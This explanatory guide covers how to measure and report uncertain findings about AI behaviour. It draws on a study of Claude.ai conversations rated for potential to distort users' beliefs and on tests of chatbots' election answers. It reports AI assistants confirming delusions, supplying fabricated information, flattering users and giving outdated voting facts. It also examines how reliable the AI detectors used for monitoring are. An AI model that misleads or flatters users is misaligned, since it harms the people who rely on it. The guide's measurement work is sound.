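# How to report uncertain AI behaviour findings to the people affected

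## What is being reported, to whom, and what counts as understanding it

A behaviour finding is a result about how an AI system acts towards people, such as how often it flatters them, misleads them or gives them wrong advice. Developers and outside researchers obtain these findings by testing a system with prepared questions or monitoring the conversations people have with it. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so monitoring relies on a detector, which is a program, often itself an AI model, that judges whether a text shows a given behaviour. Users, clinicians and regulators then have to act on the results, usually without having seen how they were produced.

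Behaviour findings take three forms. A rate finding concerns how often a behaviour occurs across many conversations, answers or users. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, could severely distort the user's view of reality. A flag is a detector's result about one conversation or answer, such as "this answer is probably wrong". An overall judgement covers a whole model or product, such as "this model seldom flatters its users" or a grade of B for honesty.

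Users cannot work out from a rate whether a particular conversation was affected, or from a flag how common the problem is. Overall judgements lose the most detail, because someone has already decided which behaviours to count and how much weight to give each.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a team reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds the behaviour in two of them. The best estimate of its rate is 1 in 500 conversations. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 140, and the method used to calculate it captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples. A larger sample narrows that range.

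It does not correct for detector error. A detector that wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless conversations will produce an apparent rate of about 1 in 1,000 for a behaviour that never happens. Missed cases lower the apparent rate. Both kinds of error also matter to the person who receives a flag, because they lower its predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are real), sometimes drastically when the behaviour is rare.

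Prepared tests also differ from real use. A tester may write one clear prompt and mark one reply, while a user may return to the same system every night for a month, upset and leaving out much of the context. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, guidance for government analysts, tells them to state how far a finding applies to other settings, especially where it rests on a small sample, a particular group or a particular period. The period is important for AI because developers replace and adjust their models often, so the measured version may have few users left by the time a notice goes out.

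People also disagree about what counts as the behaviour, for example whether warm praise for a decent poem is flattery. The Alan Turing Institute's *Communicating Uncertainty* uses the term "conceptual uncertainty" for doubt about what key words mean. A rate can change severalfold with the definition. The 1-in-1,300 estimate depends on its definition too, because it counts conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, whether or not they did.

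Sampling error is the easiest of these to quantify. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of migration statistics. Analysts can calculate the error due to sampling, but they find it harder to quantify the error due to unrepresentative samples and inaccurate answers, which may be larger. An interval around an AI finding also often leaves out errors that are hard to quantify, and readers who assume it covers all the uncertainty will be too confident.

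### Five questions that order the task

Van der Bles and colleagues reviewed research on communicating uncertainty across many fields and organized it under five questions adapted from Harold Lasswell's older model of communication: who communicates what, in what form, to whom, and to what effect. They focus on epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about something people could in principle find out, as opposed to chance in future events.

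The first question is who is reporting the finding, because the people who assess it and the people who announce it may want different things. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons programmes. The intelligence assessments behind it contained warnings about the limits of the evidence, and a later inquiry, the Butler Review, concluded that the dossier had not made those warnings clear enough. The intelligence committee had aimed to give a dispassionate assessment, but the government wanted a document to support its policy. With AI, the same company may run the test, sell the product and write the notice.

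A communicator can be uncertain about a fact, a number or a scientific hypothesis, and the review illustrates the difference with a coin. Once someone has flipped the coin and covered it, whether it shows heads is an unknown fact, and a probability of one half expresses the uncertainty. The number one half is itself slightly uncertain, because a coin that starts heads-up lands heads-up about 51% of the time. And if a trickster supplied the coin, it may have two heads, in which case the hypothesis that it is fair is wrong. A flag concerns an uncertain fact, because the answer is already right or wrong but the reader cannot see which. A rate finding is an uncertain number. An overall judgement depends on the hypothesis that the behaviours someone chose to test represent how the model behaves in general.

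The review also distinguishes direct uncertainty about a fact or number, such as the range around a rate, from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence, such as doubt about whether anyone checked the detector properly. Indirect uncertainty affects the certainty of evidence, which is how far people can rely on the evidence, whatever it shows. Certainty of evidence is separate from likelihood, which is how probable or frequent the behaviour is. A team can have excellent evidence that a behaviour is rare, or poor evidence that it is common, so if a report uses a single word such as "low" to cover both certainty and likelihood, readers can't tell which it means.

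The review lists nine ways to express direct uncertainty, from most to least precise. The most precise is a full probability distribution. Ranges, predefined categories and loose phrases such as "very likely" come lower, and at the bottom are not mentioning uncertainty and explicitly denying it. The choice between numbers, pictures and words therefore affects how much information readers get about the size of the uncertainty, with words usually giving less.

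### The readers and their decisions

A user decides whether to rely on the system, check its answers or stop using it. To make that decision, they need to know how likely problems are in the kind of conversation they have. A rate averaged over all users, including those who want help with spreadsheets, may be a poor guide for someone who mostly asks about a failing marriage.

A clinician who receives an AI output, such as a suggested diagnosis or a summary of a medical record, has to decide whether to act on it for a patient. The clinician needs to know how likely the output is to be wrong for a patient like this one, and whether there is a quick way to check it. An overall grade for the product helps little with that decision.

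Regulators decide whether to permit, restrict or investigate a system, and they look at whole populations. A rate of 1 in 1,300 may seem negligible to a single user, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that it amounts to about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. A regulator can reasonably open an investigation on weak evidence but would need much better evidence to defend a restriction.

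One notice will rarely work for all of these people. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* says that no single representation suits every audience and recommends giving the same information in several consistent forms.

### What counts as understanding

Whether a report "worked" depends on what the experimenter measured. Five outcomes come up repeatedly:

- recall of the exact figure, as when a reader can repeat "1 in 1,300" an hour later;
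- grasp of its meaning, often called gist, as when a reader knows that the behaviour is rare or which of two systems shows it more;
- the decision, meaning what the reader does or, more often in experiments, what the reader intends to do;
- trust, which may attach to the number or to the people who published it, a distinction that van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, built into their experiments;
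- preference, meaning which version the reader likes best.

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on another. In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, a small study, most participants could repeat the percentage they had seen, but several misremembered the verbal label, for example recalling "slightly elevated risk" as "small risk". Only one adequately recalled the advice to visit a doctor.

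Tiede and Gaissmaier (2023), in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*, used factual questions to measure knowledge separately from the quality of decisions. They gave 665 people figures on six invented drugs for multiple sclerosis, either as numbers or as icon arrays (grids of small symbols with the affected cases marked). Two of the drugs were objectively better than their closest rivals, so the researchers could mark choices as right or wrong. Without a time limit, the format affected answers to the factual questions but had no detectable effect on how well people chose. Time pressure reduced knowledge more with icon arrays than with numbers. When three drugs appeared as numbers and three as icon arrays, participants tended to favour the drugs shown as icon arrays because of the presentation alone.

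Asking readers which format they prefer does not solve the problem. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) let 80 students choose between numbers and graphs for information about painkillers and assigned another 80 a format at random. Of those given a choice, 50 took graphs, but they were no better at reading graphs than those who took numbers. Having a choice slightly improved knowledge of exact figures but did not improve understanding of the gist or knowledge overall. It also made students rate their format as more attractive. Appearance can affect trust too. Respondents in *Differences in Data Trustworthiness and Risk Perception between Bar Graphs and Pictograms* tended to judge the same data more reliable when it was shown in pictograms than in bar graphs.

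Each format for reporting a number makes some mental operations easy and others hard. Suppose an update cuts wrong answers from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. "Half as many errors" is simple and impressive, but it doesn't let a reader work out how many errors the update prevents. The absolute rates make it easy to see that the update prevents 2 errors per 1,000 answers, but they also make the improvement look small. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) describes this pattern in health research, where relative differences have more effect on how effective something seems and on what people intend to do, while absolute probabilities lead to more accurate calculations. It concludes that no format is best for every outcome, so a communicator has to choose the outcome before choosing the format.

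The display format sometimes hardly matters. McDowell and Kause (2021), in *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, ran an online experiment with about 1,700 completed surveys and found no differences between tables, bar graphs and icon arrays, though they note that a larger sample might reveal small ones. The content did matter, and participants who read only that evidence was lacking still estimated that the treatment would improve outcomes by 30–50% over a placebo. People who read "we do not know how often this happens" in a notice about an AI system may likewise fill the gap with their own guesses.

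### Evidence from outside AI

Nearly all of this research comes from medicine and other fields outside AI, and it covers the five outcomes unevenly. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) collects experiments in which lay people read a single health probability. It counts 282 findings on how large or worrying the probability seemed, 67 on intentions or behaviour, and 16 on trust. Most of the experiments on action measured short-term responses. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues found no systematic investigation of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions. Results on forecasts are more encouraging. Joslyn and LeClerc asked participants to play a road-maintenance company deciding whether to pay for salting, and those who saw the uncertainty in the weather forecast made better decisions and trusted the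 forecast more.

*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* examines a setting closer to AI. Participants used Information Tracer, a tool that reports signs of coordinated campaigns behind links shared online. More numerate participants read the tool's figures more accurately, but the study detected no association between numeracy and participants' ratings of whether a link belonged to a campaign. So the gap between reading a figure and judging what it means appears with software output as well as medical leaflets.

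Basic habits of reading numbers probably carry over from health to AI, since a percentage works the same way whether it counts side effects or wrong answers. Other conclusions are less likely to carry over. Patients seldom enjoy the condition they are reading about, but Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs or choices. People who liked a behaviour may dismiss a warning about it. A notice about an AI system may also come from the company that sells it, which gives readers more reason to distrust it than a researcher's leaflet on an invented drug. The evidence is even less applicable to clinicians and regulators, because the Making Numbers Meaningful review excluded studies of professional audiences. Many participants in these experiments also had nothing at stake. The students in *The Lure of Beauty*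 were not choosing a painkiller to take, and nobody in the multiple sclerosis experiment was choosing a treatment they would receive.

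## Establishing what the evidence supports

Before anyone writes up a behaviour finding, someone has to check what the testers counted, how much chance and detector errors could have changed the result, and whether the test resembles real use. The 1-in-1,300 estimate is a good example to practise on because the published details make most of these checks possible.

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of those from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential distortion:

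- reality distortion, where the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs;
- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant;
- action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions, or the wording of personal messages.

Anthropic puts the severe rates at about 1 in 1,300, 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000 conversations respectively.

### Pinning down the count

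The word "potential" is easily lost when reporting these findings, but it matters because the researchers usually could not see what a user went on to believe or do. A severe rating for reality distortion means, for example, that the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information while the user hardly pushed back. Faulty code, wrong calculations and role-play that the user entered knowingly do not count. Reporting 1 in 1,300 as a rate of harm or of wrong answers would therefore be a mistake.

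The team searched separately for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had drafted. It found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). This search included conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the 0.048% is not just the harmful portion of the 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many misled users never notice or never come back to say so. That is reasonable if the detectors produce few false positives, but the team had only a handful of positive examples to refine them with.

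The reported rate also depends heavily on the severity threshold. Moderate reality distortion potential appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations, so a report on "moderate or severe" potential would give a rate of about 1 in 200, six times the severe rate. The two rates are easy to confuse. In their lay summary, Sharma and colleagues put severe risks at under 0.1% of conversations overall and add that rates "spike considerably" in personal domains. The paper's rate for conversations about relationships and lifestyle is roughly 8%, but that figure covers moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. The matching figure for all conversations is at most about 1.9%, so the increase is roughly fourfold or more, not the eightyfold that a reader would infer from comparing 8% with 0.1%.

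Readers also cannot add the three severe rates to find the share of conversations with at least one kind of severe distortion, because one conversation may show more than one kind. That share is between 1 in 1,300, if the other two kinds always occur alongside reality distortion, and about 1 in 700, if the three never overlap.

The rate is per conversation, which might be one question about a recipe or 200 messages about a divorce. The denominator is every conversation in the sample, including the large share about software. Dividing the number of severe cases by only the 110,233 conversations that passed the first screening would give about 1 in 100. Both rates are correct, but only the one based on the full sample describes Claude.ai as a whole.

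A complete description also includes the period and the model version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of conversations that week, Haiku 4.5 about 22% and Opus 4.5 about 13%, so the estimate describes a mixture of models and may not hold for any one of them. It may also be out of date. In a separate sample of conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

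### Sampling intervals and zero counts

Sharma and colleagues calculated their 95% confidence intervals with the Wilson method, which works well for rare events:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of conversations and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The paper gives the severe reality distortion rate as 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. The formula gives an interval from 0.072% to 0.081%, or from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 1,240. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is almost the same for a sample this large, but with few cases its lower limit can fall below zero, as it does for two cases in 1,000 conversations.

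Both formulas assume independent observations. Conversations with the same user tend to be similar, as do answers to reworded versions of one question, so they provide less information than the same number of independent observations. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for model evaluations, recommends reporting a standard error with every score and calculating it by cluster when questions come in related groups. On some popular tests, the clustered standard error was more than three times the one calculated without clustering.

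Ignoring clusters can make a result look more precise than it is. Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about elections, using over 200 prompts on the US midterms in three variations each, or over 600 in all. If the three variations always succeeded or failed together, 600 answers would carry no more information than 200, and the proper interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as one that treated every answer as independent. More generally, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

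Sometimes a team finds no cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. A team that finds no cases in 500 conversations can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.6%, or 1 in 170, but it can't say that the behaviour never occurs. If a behaviour affects 1 in 1,300 conversations, there is about a 68% chance that a sample of 500 will contain no cases. To lower the upper bound to 1 in 1,300, the team would need about 3,900 conversations without a case.

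The rule also assumes that the team would recognize any case it saw. Sharma and colleagues detected no actual value judgment distortion in their 1.5 million conversations, and 3 divided by n would put the upper bound at 1 in 500,000. But they could not find positive examples to test their detector on, so nobody knows what share of real cases it would catch. If it catches only one case in ten, the bound is ten times higher, and if it catches none, the zero is uninformative. The researchers warn against reading the zero as evidence of absence.

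### Correcting for detector error

Two properties of a detector determine how far its errors distort a rate. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines real cases and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

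true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When a behaviour is rare, the estimate of its true rate depends mostly on specificity. Even at 99.9% specificity, false flags alone would produce an apparent rate of 0.1%, higher than the 0.076% of conversations that Opus 4.5 flagged for severe reality distortion. Correcting for those false flags would give a negative rate, which is impossible, so the specificity on this traffic must have been higher than 99.9%. The estimate changes greatly depending on how much higher it was. The table shows the true rates consistent with 760 flags per million conversations, using made-up sensitivities of 80% and 50%.

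| Specificity | False flags per million | Real cases per million at 80% sensitivity | Real cases per million at 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 950 | 1,520 |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 825 | 1,320 |
| 99.95% | about 500 | 325 | 520 |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | impossible | impossible |

The possible values in the table run from about 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 660, a far wider range than the sampling interval of 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 1,240.

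Choosing a row requires knowing how well the detector performs on severe cases, which the paper's validation does not establish. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on seven scales, covering the three kinds of distortion and four related factors such as the user's vulnerability, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one severity level 96% of the time. The often-repeated claim of over 95% agreement with human labels refers to the 96% figure.

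Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A detector can pass even if it rates moderate conversations as severe, which is the mistake that would inflate the severe rate. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so if Opus 4.5 had rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about half of the severe cases it reported. Sharma and colleagues give no sensitivity or specificity for the severe category.

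Fifty conversations are too few to measure specificity precisely. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the detector had flagged none, by the rule for zero counts the false-flag rate could still be as high as 6%. Showing that the detector flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with none flagged. The validation conversations were also unusual, because they came from users who had left feedback and the team included extra conversations that an earlier detector had rated severe. This is a sensible way to test whether a detector recognizes severe cases, but the detector's specificity may be quite different on everyday requests for recipes and spreadsheets.

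The first screening step affects both kinds of error. It probably prevents many false flags, because most harmless conversations never reach Opus 4.5, though the team did not formally evaluate this. But if Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe, there would be about 1,100 false flags, nearly as many as the roughly 1,140 severe conversations it reported.

The screening also misses real cases. In a check on 5,000 feedback conversations, it discarded 11.7% of those that the full detectors rated as moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. If it missed severe reality distortion at the same rate in the main sample, correcting for that alone would raise the estimate from 0.076% to about 0.086%, or 1 in 1,160.

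A cheaper check than reading 30,000 harmless conversations is to have people read a random selection of the flagged ones, which gives the predictive value directly. Then:

true rate = observed rate × predictive value ÷ sensitivity

Suppose reviewers read 200 flagged conversations and agree with 150 of the flags. The predictive value is 75%, and correct flags make up 0.057% of all conversations. If the detector also misses a fifth of real cases, the true rate is about 0.071%. Estimating the share of missed cases takes the most work, because reviewers would have to search a very large number of unflagged conversations to find a few real cases. Privacy is another obstacle. In this study, automated classifiers processed the main sample and no person read the raw conversations, so auditing the flags would have needed users' permission.

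Sharma and colleagues caution that their method gives a broad picture, not a high-precision estimate. The evidence supports a statement such as "an AI detector rated about 1 in 1,300 Claude.ai conversations in one week of December 2025 as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs". Writing "1 in 1,300 conversations distort users' beliefs" in a notice would claim more than the study measured, and adding the narrow sampling interval would make that claim look even firmer than it is.

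### From conversations to people

Someone who uses an assistant most days will want to know their own chance of having such a conversation, which can be much higher than the rate per conversation. If every conversation carried the same independent risk of 1 in 1,300, a person who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 21% chance of at least one such conversation that year (1 − (1,299/1,300)³⁰⁰).

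The assumption of independence is almost certainly wrong, because people differ in what they talk about. Someone who keeps returning with the same suspicion about a neighbour may have many affected conversations, while a programmer has none. If 1,000 users have 300 conversations each, a rate of 1 in 1,300 means that about 231 of the 300,000 conversations are affected. If these fall at random, about 206 users have at least one. If each affected user has 20, only about 12 users are involved. The rate per conversation is the same in both cases, but the second is a serious problem for about 1% of users rather than a small risk spread widely.

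There are good reasons to expect some concentration among certain users. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion potential was more common in conversations where the user seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant or dependent on it, which tend to last longer than one conversation. But they did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so their results cannot show how concentrated the problem is. The 21% is a calculation based on an assumption, and would have to be labelled as such in a notice. To report a rate per user, the developer has to count users, preferably over a stated period and with separate figures for light and heavy use.

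### Whether the test resembles real use

The Claude.ai study at least used real conversations, but many findings come from prepared questions. For these findings, the difference between the test and ordinary use can matter more than any of the calculations above. A dispute over election answers in autumn 2026 is an example.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The testers asked the services popular questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

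According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface, which lets programmers connect their own software to a model. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

The objection is plausible in principle. A model reached through a developer interface may lack instructions, filters or tools that the consumer app supplies. Web search is especially important for election dates and deadlines. Anthropic says Claude learns from a fixed dataset and won't know about recent developments unless it looks them up, which it can do when web search is on. A test with search turned off could therefore measure how outdated the model's training data is, while a voter using the app might get a current answer.

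Companies have raised this objection before. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on an earlier election test that used Meta's Llama 2, a Meta spokesman replied that the public would use a different product, Meta AI, and that most of its responses to the same prompts directed people to authoritative sources.

Still, a difference between the interfaces doesn't show that the interface affected the result, and "comparable" is too vague to rule it out. Testers could largely settle this by running the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, with the same search settings. Miller's guide recommends comparing models question by question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others, and the same approach works for two versions of one product. The testers could then publish the error rate for each interface and an interval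 for the difference. Until someone does this, the one-in-three figure for Claude should carry a note about the interface, because it may not apply to people who use the app.

Even a test on the right interface can misrepresent how people use a chatbot. Autocomplete suggestions reflect what people type into a search engine, but someone talking to a chatbot may explain their circumstances and ask follow-up questions. Language also matters. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The overall figure of 13.9% also weights each of the seven services by the number of answers tested, but voters do not divide their questions among the services in those proportions.

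Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates from a week's use that about 0.51% of US Claude.ai conversations specifically concerned elections or voting. An error rate of one in three for voting questions could therefore affect only a very small share of all conversations. But the rate among voting questions is the relevant one for a voter who asks about a deadline.

The behaviour also needs a precise name. In the same October sample, 5.9% of voting answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day, which is well under half the share that were wrong or outdated. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were "incomplete or outdated". Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a Forum AI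 study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Any of these figures, from 5.9% to 90%, could appear under the headline "chatbots get elections wrong". The tests also used different questions and sets of chatbots, so comparing their results gives little evidence of whether the systems were improving.

Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. The one-in-four rate may therefore have been out of date for people who asked Copilot how to vote in November.

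## Writing the number

A correct rate can still give readers the wrong impression, depending on how a notice expresses it. Take the finding that an AI detector rated about 1 in 1,300 Claude.ai conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. A notice could give that rate in at least five ways:

- about 0.08% of conversations;
- about 8 in 10,000 conversations;
- about 1 in 1,300 conversations;
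- about 76,000 conversations a day, on a service that has 100 million;
- about 9,992 in 10,000 conversations without a severe rating.

The first wording makes the problem look negligible, and the last makes the system look almost perfectly safe. "1 in 1,300" draws attention to the one, so readers may wonder whether it was their own conversation. The daily total makes readers think of many affected users, but nobody can tell from "76,000" alone how likely a problem is in a single conversation. "8 in 10,000" is probably the most neutral wording, although few people can easily picture a group of 10,000.

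These are guesses about readers, and experiments support some of them better than others. The largest collection of such experiments is Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of systematic reviews on presenting health numbers to lay people. None of the experiments used findings about AI, so everything below is extrapolated from research on health numbers or, for ranges, partly from research on official statistics and news.

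### How the reviews sort the evidence

The reviewers classify every result by format, by the outcome the researchers measured and by task, which is what readers had to do with the number. In a "point task", readers judge one probability, and in a "difference task" they judge the gap between two. In other tasks, they follow a probability over time or weigh several at once, such as those of a drug's risks and benefits. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker explain that an experiment comparing percentages, icon arrays and bar charts on three outcomes produces nine separate findings.

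*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) sorts 1,119 findings from 316 papers. It concludes, for example, that people tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays for showing a difference, while research on single probabilities has found no consistent preference. Many of the findings come from the same participants, so a conclusion backed by ten findings may rest on far fewer experiments.

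Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) set out rules for grading evidence in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*. Pairs of reviewers scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, and the team then graded the evidence for each conclusion. Evidence is "strong" if two or more findings largely agree and at least one is highly credible. The grade describes how consistent and well conducted the research is, not how large the effect is, so evidence for a finding of no difference can also be strong.

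### A single rate

Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people perceive a probability as larger, or worry about it more, when they read it as "1 in 20" than as "5%" or "5 in 100". Sixteen of 22 findings showed the effect. One set of experiments found it only at some probability levels, so it may be weaker or stronger at 1 in 1,300 than at 1 in 20. Three findings also provide moderate evidence that the "1 in x" format has more influence on what people intend to do.

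The format's wording raises readers' concern even though the rate is the same. That makes it tempting for anyone who wants readers to take a warning seriously, and a reason for suspicion when a critic of a product uses it.

Strong evidence suggests that a number seems equally large to readers whether it is written as a percentage or as "x in 100". It is less clear which format they remember or look up more accurately. One highly credible finding favoured percentages over rates per 1,000 and over giving both together, but others showed no difference or the opposite.

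*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues, 2020) tested the two formats on 245 students and patients in Croatia. Participants read two short summaries of medical evidence containing statements such as "effective for 4 out of 10 people" or "effective for 40%". They then answered multiple-choice questions that always used the opposite format from the text, so they had to convert the numbers. The researchers found no difference in comprehension between the formats.

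For side effects, the data supported this null result, favouring "no difference" over "some difference" by nearly 8 to 1. For treatment effects the ratio was only about 1.6 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way. Turning 40% into 4 out of 10 is also much easier than turning 0.08% into 8 in 10,000, so the formats may be less interchangeable for rare behaviours.

A better reason to avoid percentages for very low rates is that they need decimals. In a large study that Ancker and colleagues rate as highly credible, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and recall worsened with each extra decimal place, up to three. People also trusted percentages most when they had no more than one decimal place. The published figure of 0.076% has three. Rounding it to 0.08% helps a little, but writing "8 in 10,000" removes the decimals.

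Readers need to know what a number counts, whatever its format. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who develop patient decision aids, contrasts "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" with "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". The guide recommends the second sentence because it names the group and the period. "There is a 0.08% chance of distortion" names neither, so someone could take it as the chance per message, per conversation or per user.

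### Icon arrays and bar charts

An icon array is a grid that shows 4 in 100 as 4 coloured figures among 96 white ones. Ancker and colleagues conclude that a probability seems smaller to people in a grid than as a number. They grade the evidence as strong, although five of the 12 findings showed no detectable difference. Showing a grid alongside a rate such as "4 in 100", rather than in place of it, does not change people's perceptions or worry. There is moderate evidence that adding a grid to a "1 in x" rate makes the probability seem smaller, which would offset some of the inflation that format causes.

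The picture should include the unaffected cases. People perceive a larger probability when they see only the four coloured figures than when they see all 100. Five highly credible findings showed this for single probabilities, while five others, mostly of moderate credibility, showed no difference. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for differences between two probabilities, based on five findings that agree. Graphics that show only affected cases also influence people's intentions more.

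Coverage of AI failures often resembles these affected-only pictures, showing disturbing excerpts from the chats a detector caught but not the thousands of ordinary conversations around them. Health research has found moderate evidence that anecdotes about people who suffered a side effect also make it seem more likely. A notice can use an example to explain what "distorting the user's beliefs" means, but it should give the rate beside the example and say that such cases are rare.

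In an icon array, human figures and plain blocks make a risk seem equally large, though people remember the number better with human figures. Scattering the coloured icons instead of grouping them probably doesn't change how large the risk seems.

Very low rates are hard to draw. An icon array showing 8 in 10,000 needs a grid of 100 by 100, and on a phone each symbol would be less than a millimetre wide. Bar charts are worse, because on a ten-centimetre axis from 0 to 100%, the bar for 0.08% would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high. Shortening the axis to make the bar visible turns the chart into an affected-only graphic. Two findings suggest that, even with ordinary probabilities, bar charts make a risk look larger than icon arrays do.

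Software companies have little evidence for choosing animated or clickable displays over still pictures. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) found only 24 studies of such displays among 181 on health graphics. The displays had no consistent advantage over still pictures, and in one study, people who drew their own graph were worse at choosing the best treatment. More elaborate tools might do better, but nobody has yet shown that they do, and still pictures also work on paper.

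### Why two rates need a common denominator

The "1 in x" format causes the most trouble in comparisons, because a bigger x means a smaller risk. The Claude.ai study produced rates for three kinds of severe distortion. The table converts the rounded "1 in x" rates to shared denominators.

| Severe potential for | As "1 in x" | In 10,000 conversations | In 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
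| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 8 | 77 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 5 | 48 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 2 | 17 |

Someone skimming the second column could easily take action distortion for the most common kind. Finding the difference between two rates is even harder. Subtracting 1,300 from 2,100 gives 800, but the difference between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 2,100 is about 1 in 3,400. A common denominator makes it easy to see that this difference is about 3 in 10,000. Whole numbers out of 10,000 are precise enough for that comparison, but 100,000 is a better denominator for the ratio between the most and least common kinds, because rounding 1.7 in 10,000 up to 2 makes a 4.6-fold difference look fourfold.

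*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that people calculate differences more accurately from rates such as "25 in 100" than from percentages or "1 in x". Four highly credible findings supported this, and a fifth, from a small study, detected no difference between formats. Adding a graphic to the numbers also helped. The reviewers add that it is better not to make readers calculate at all, so a notice should state the difference.

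Another argument for common denominators is that people notice the count and neglect the size of the group, but this effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (UXmatters, 2011) describes a study that asked which disease was more dangerous, one that kills 1,286 in 10,000 people or one that kills 24 in 100. People judged the first more dangerous, even though it kills about 13% and the second kills 24%. However, Ancker and colleagues considered nine findings on changing the denominator, including a classic pair of experiments with the same pattern, and judged them too inconsistent to support a conclusion. The case for matching denominators therefore rests mainly on the firmer evidence about calculation.

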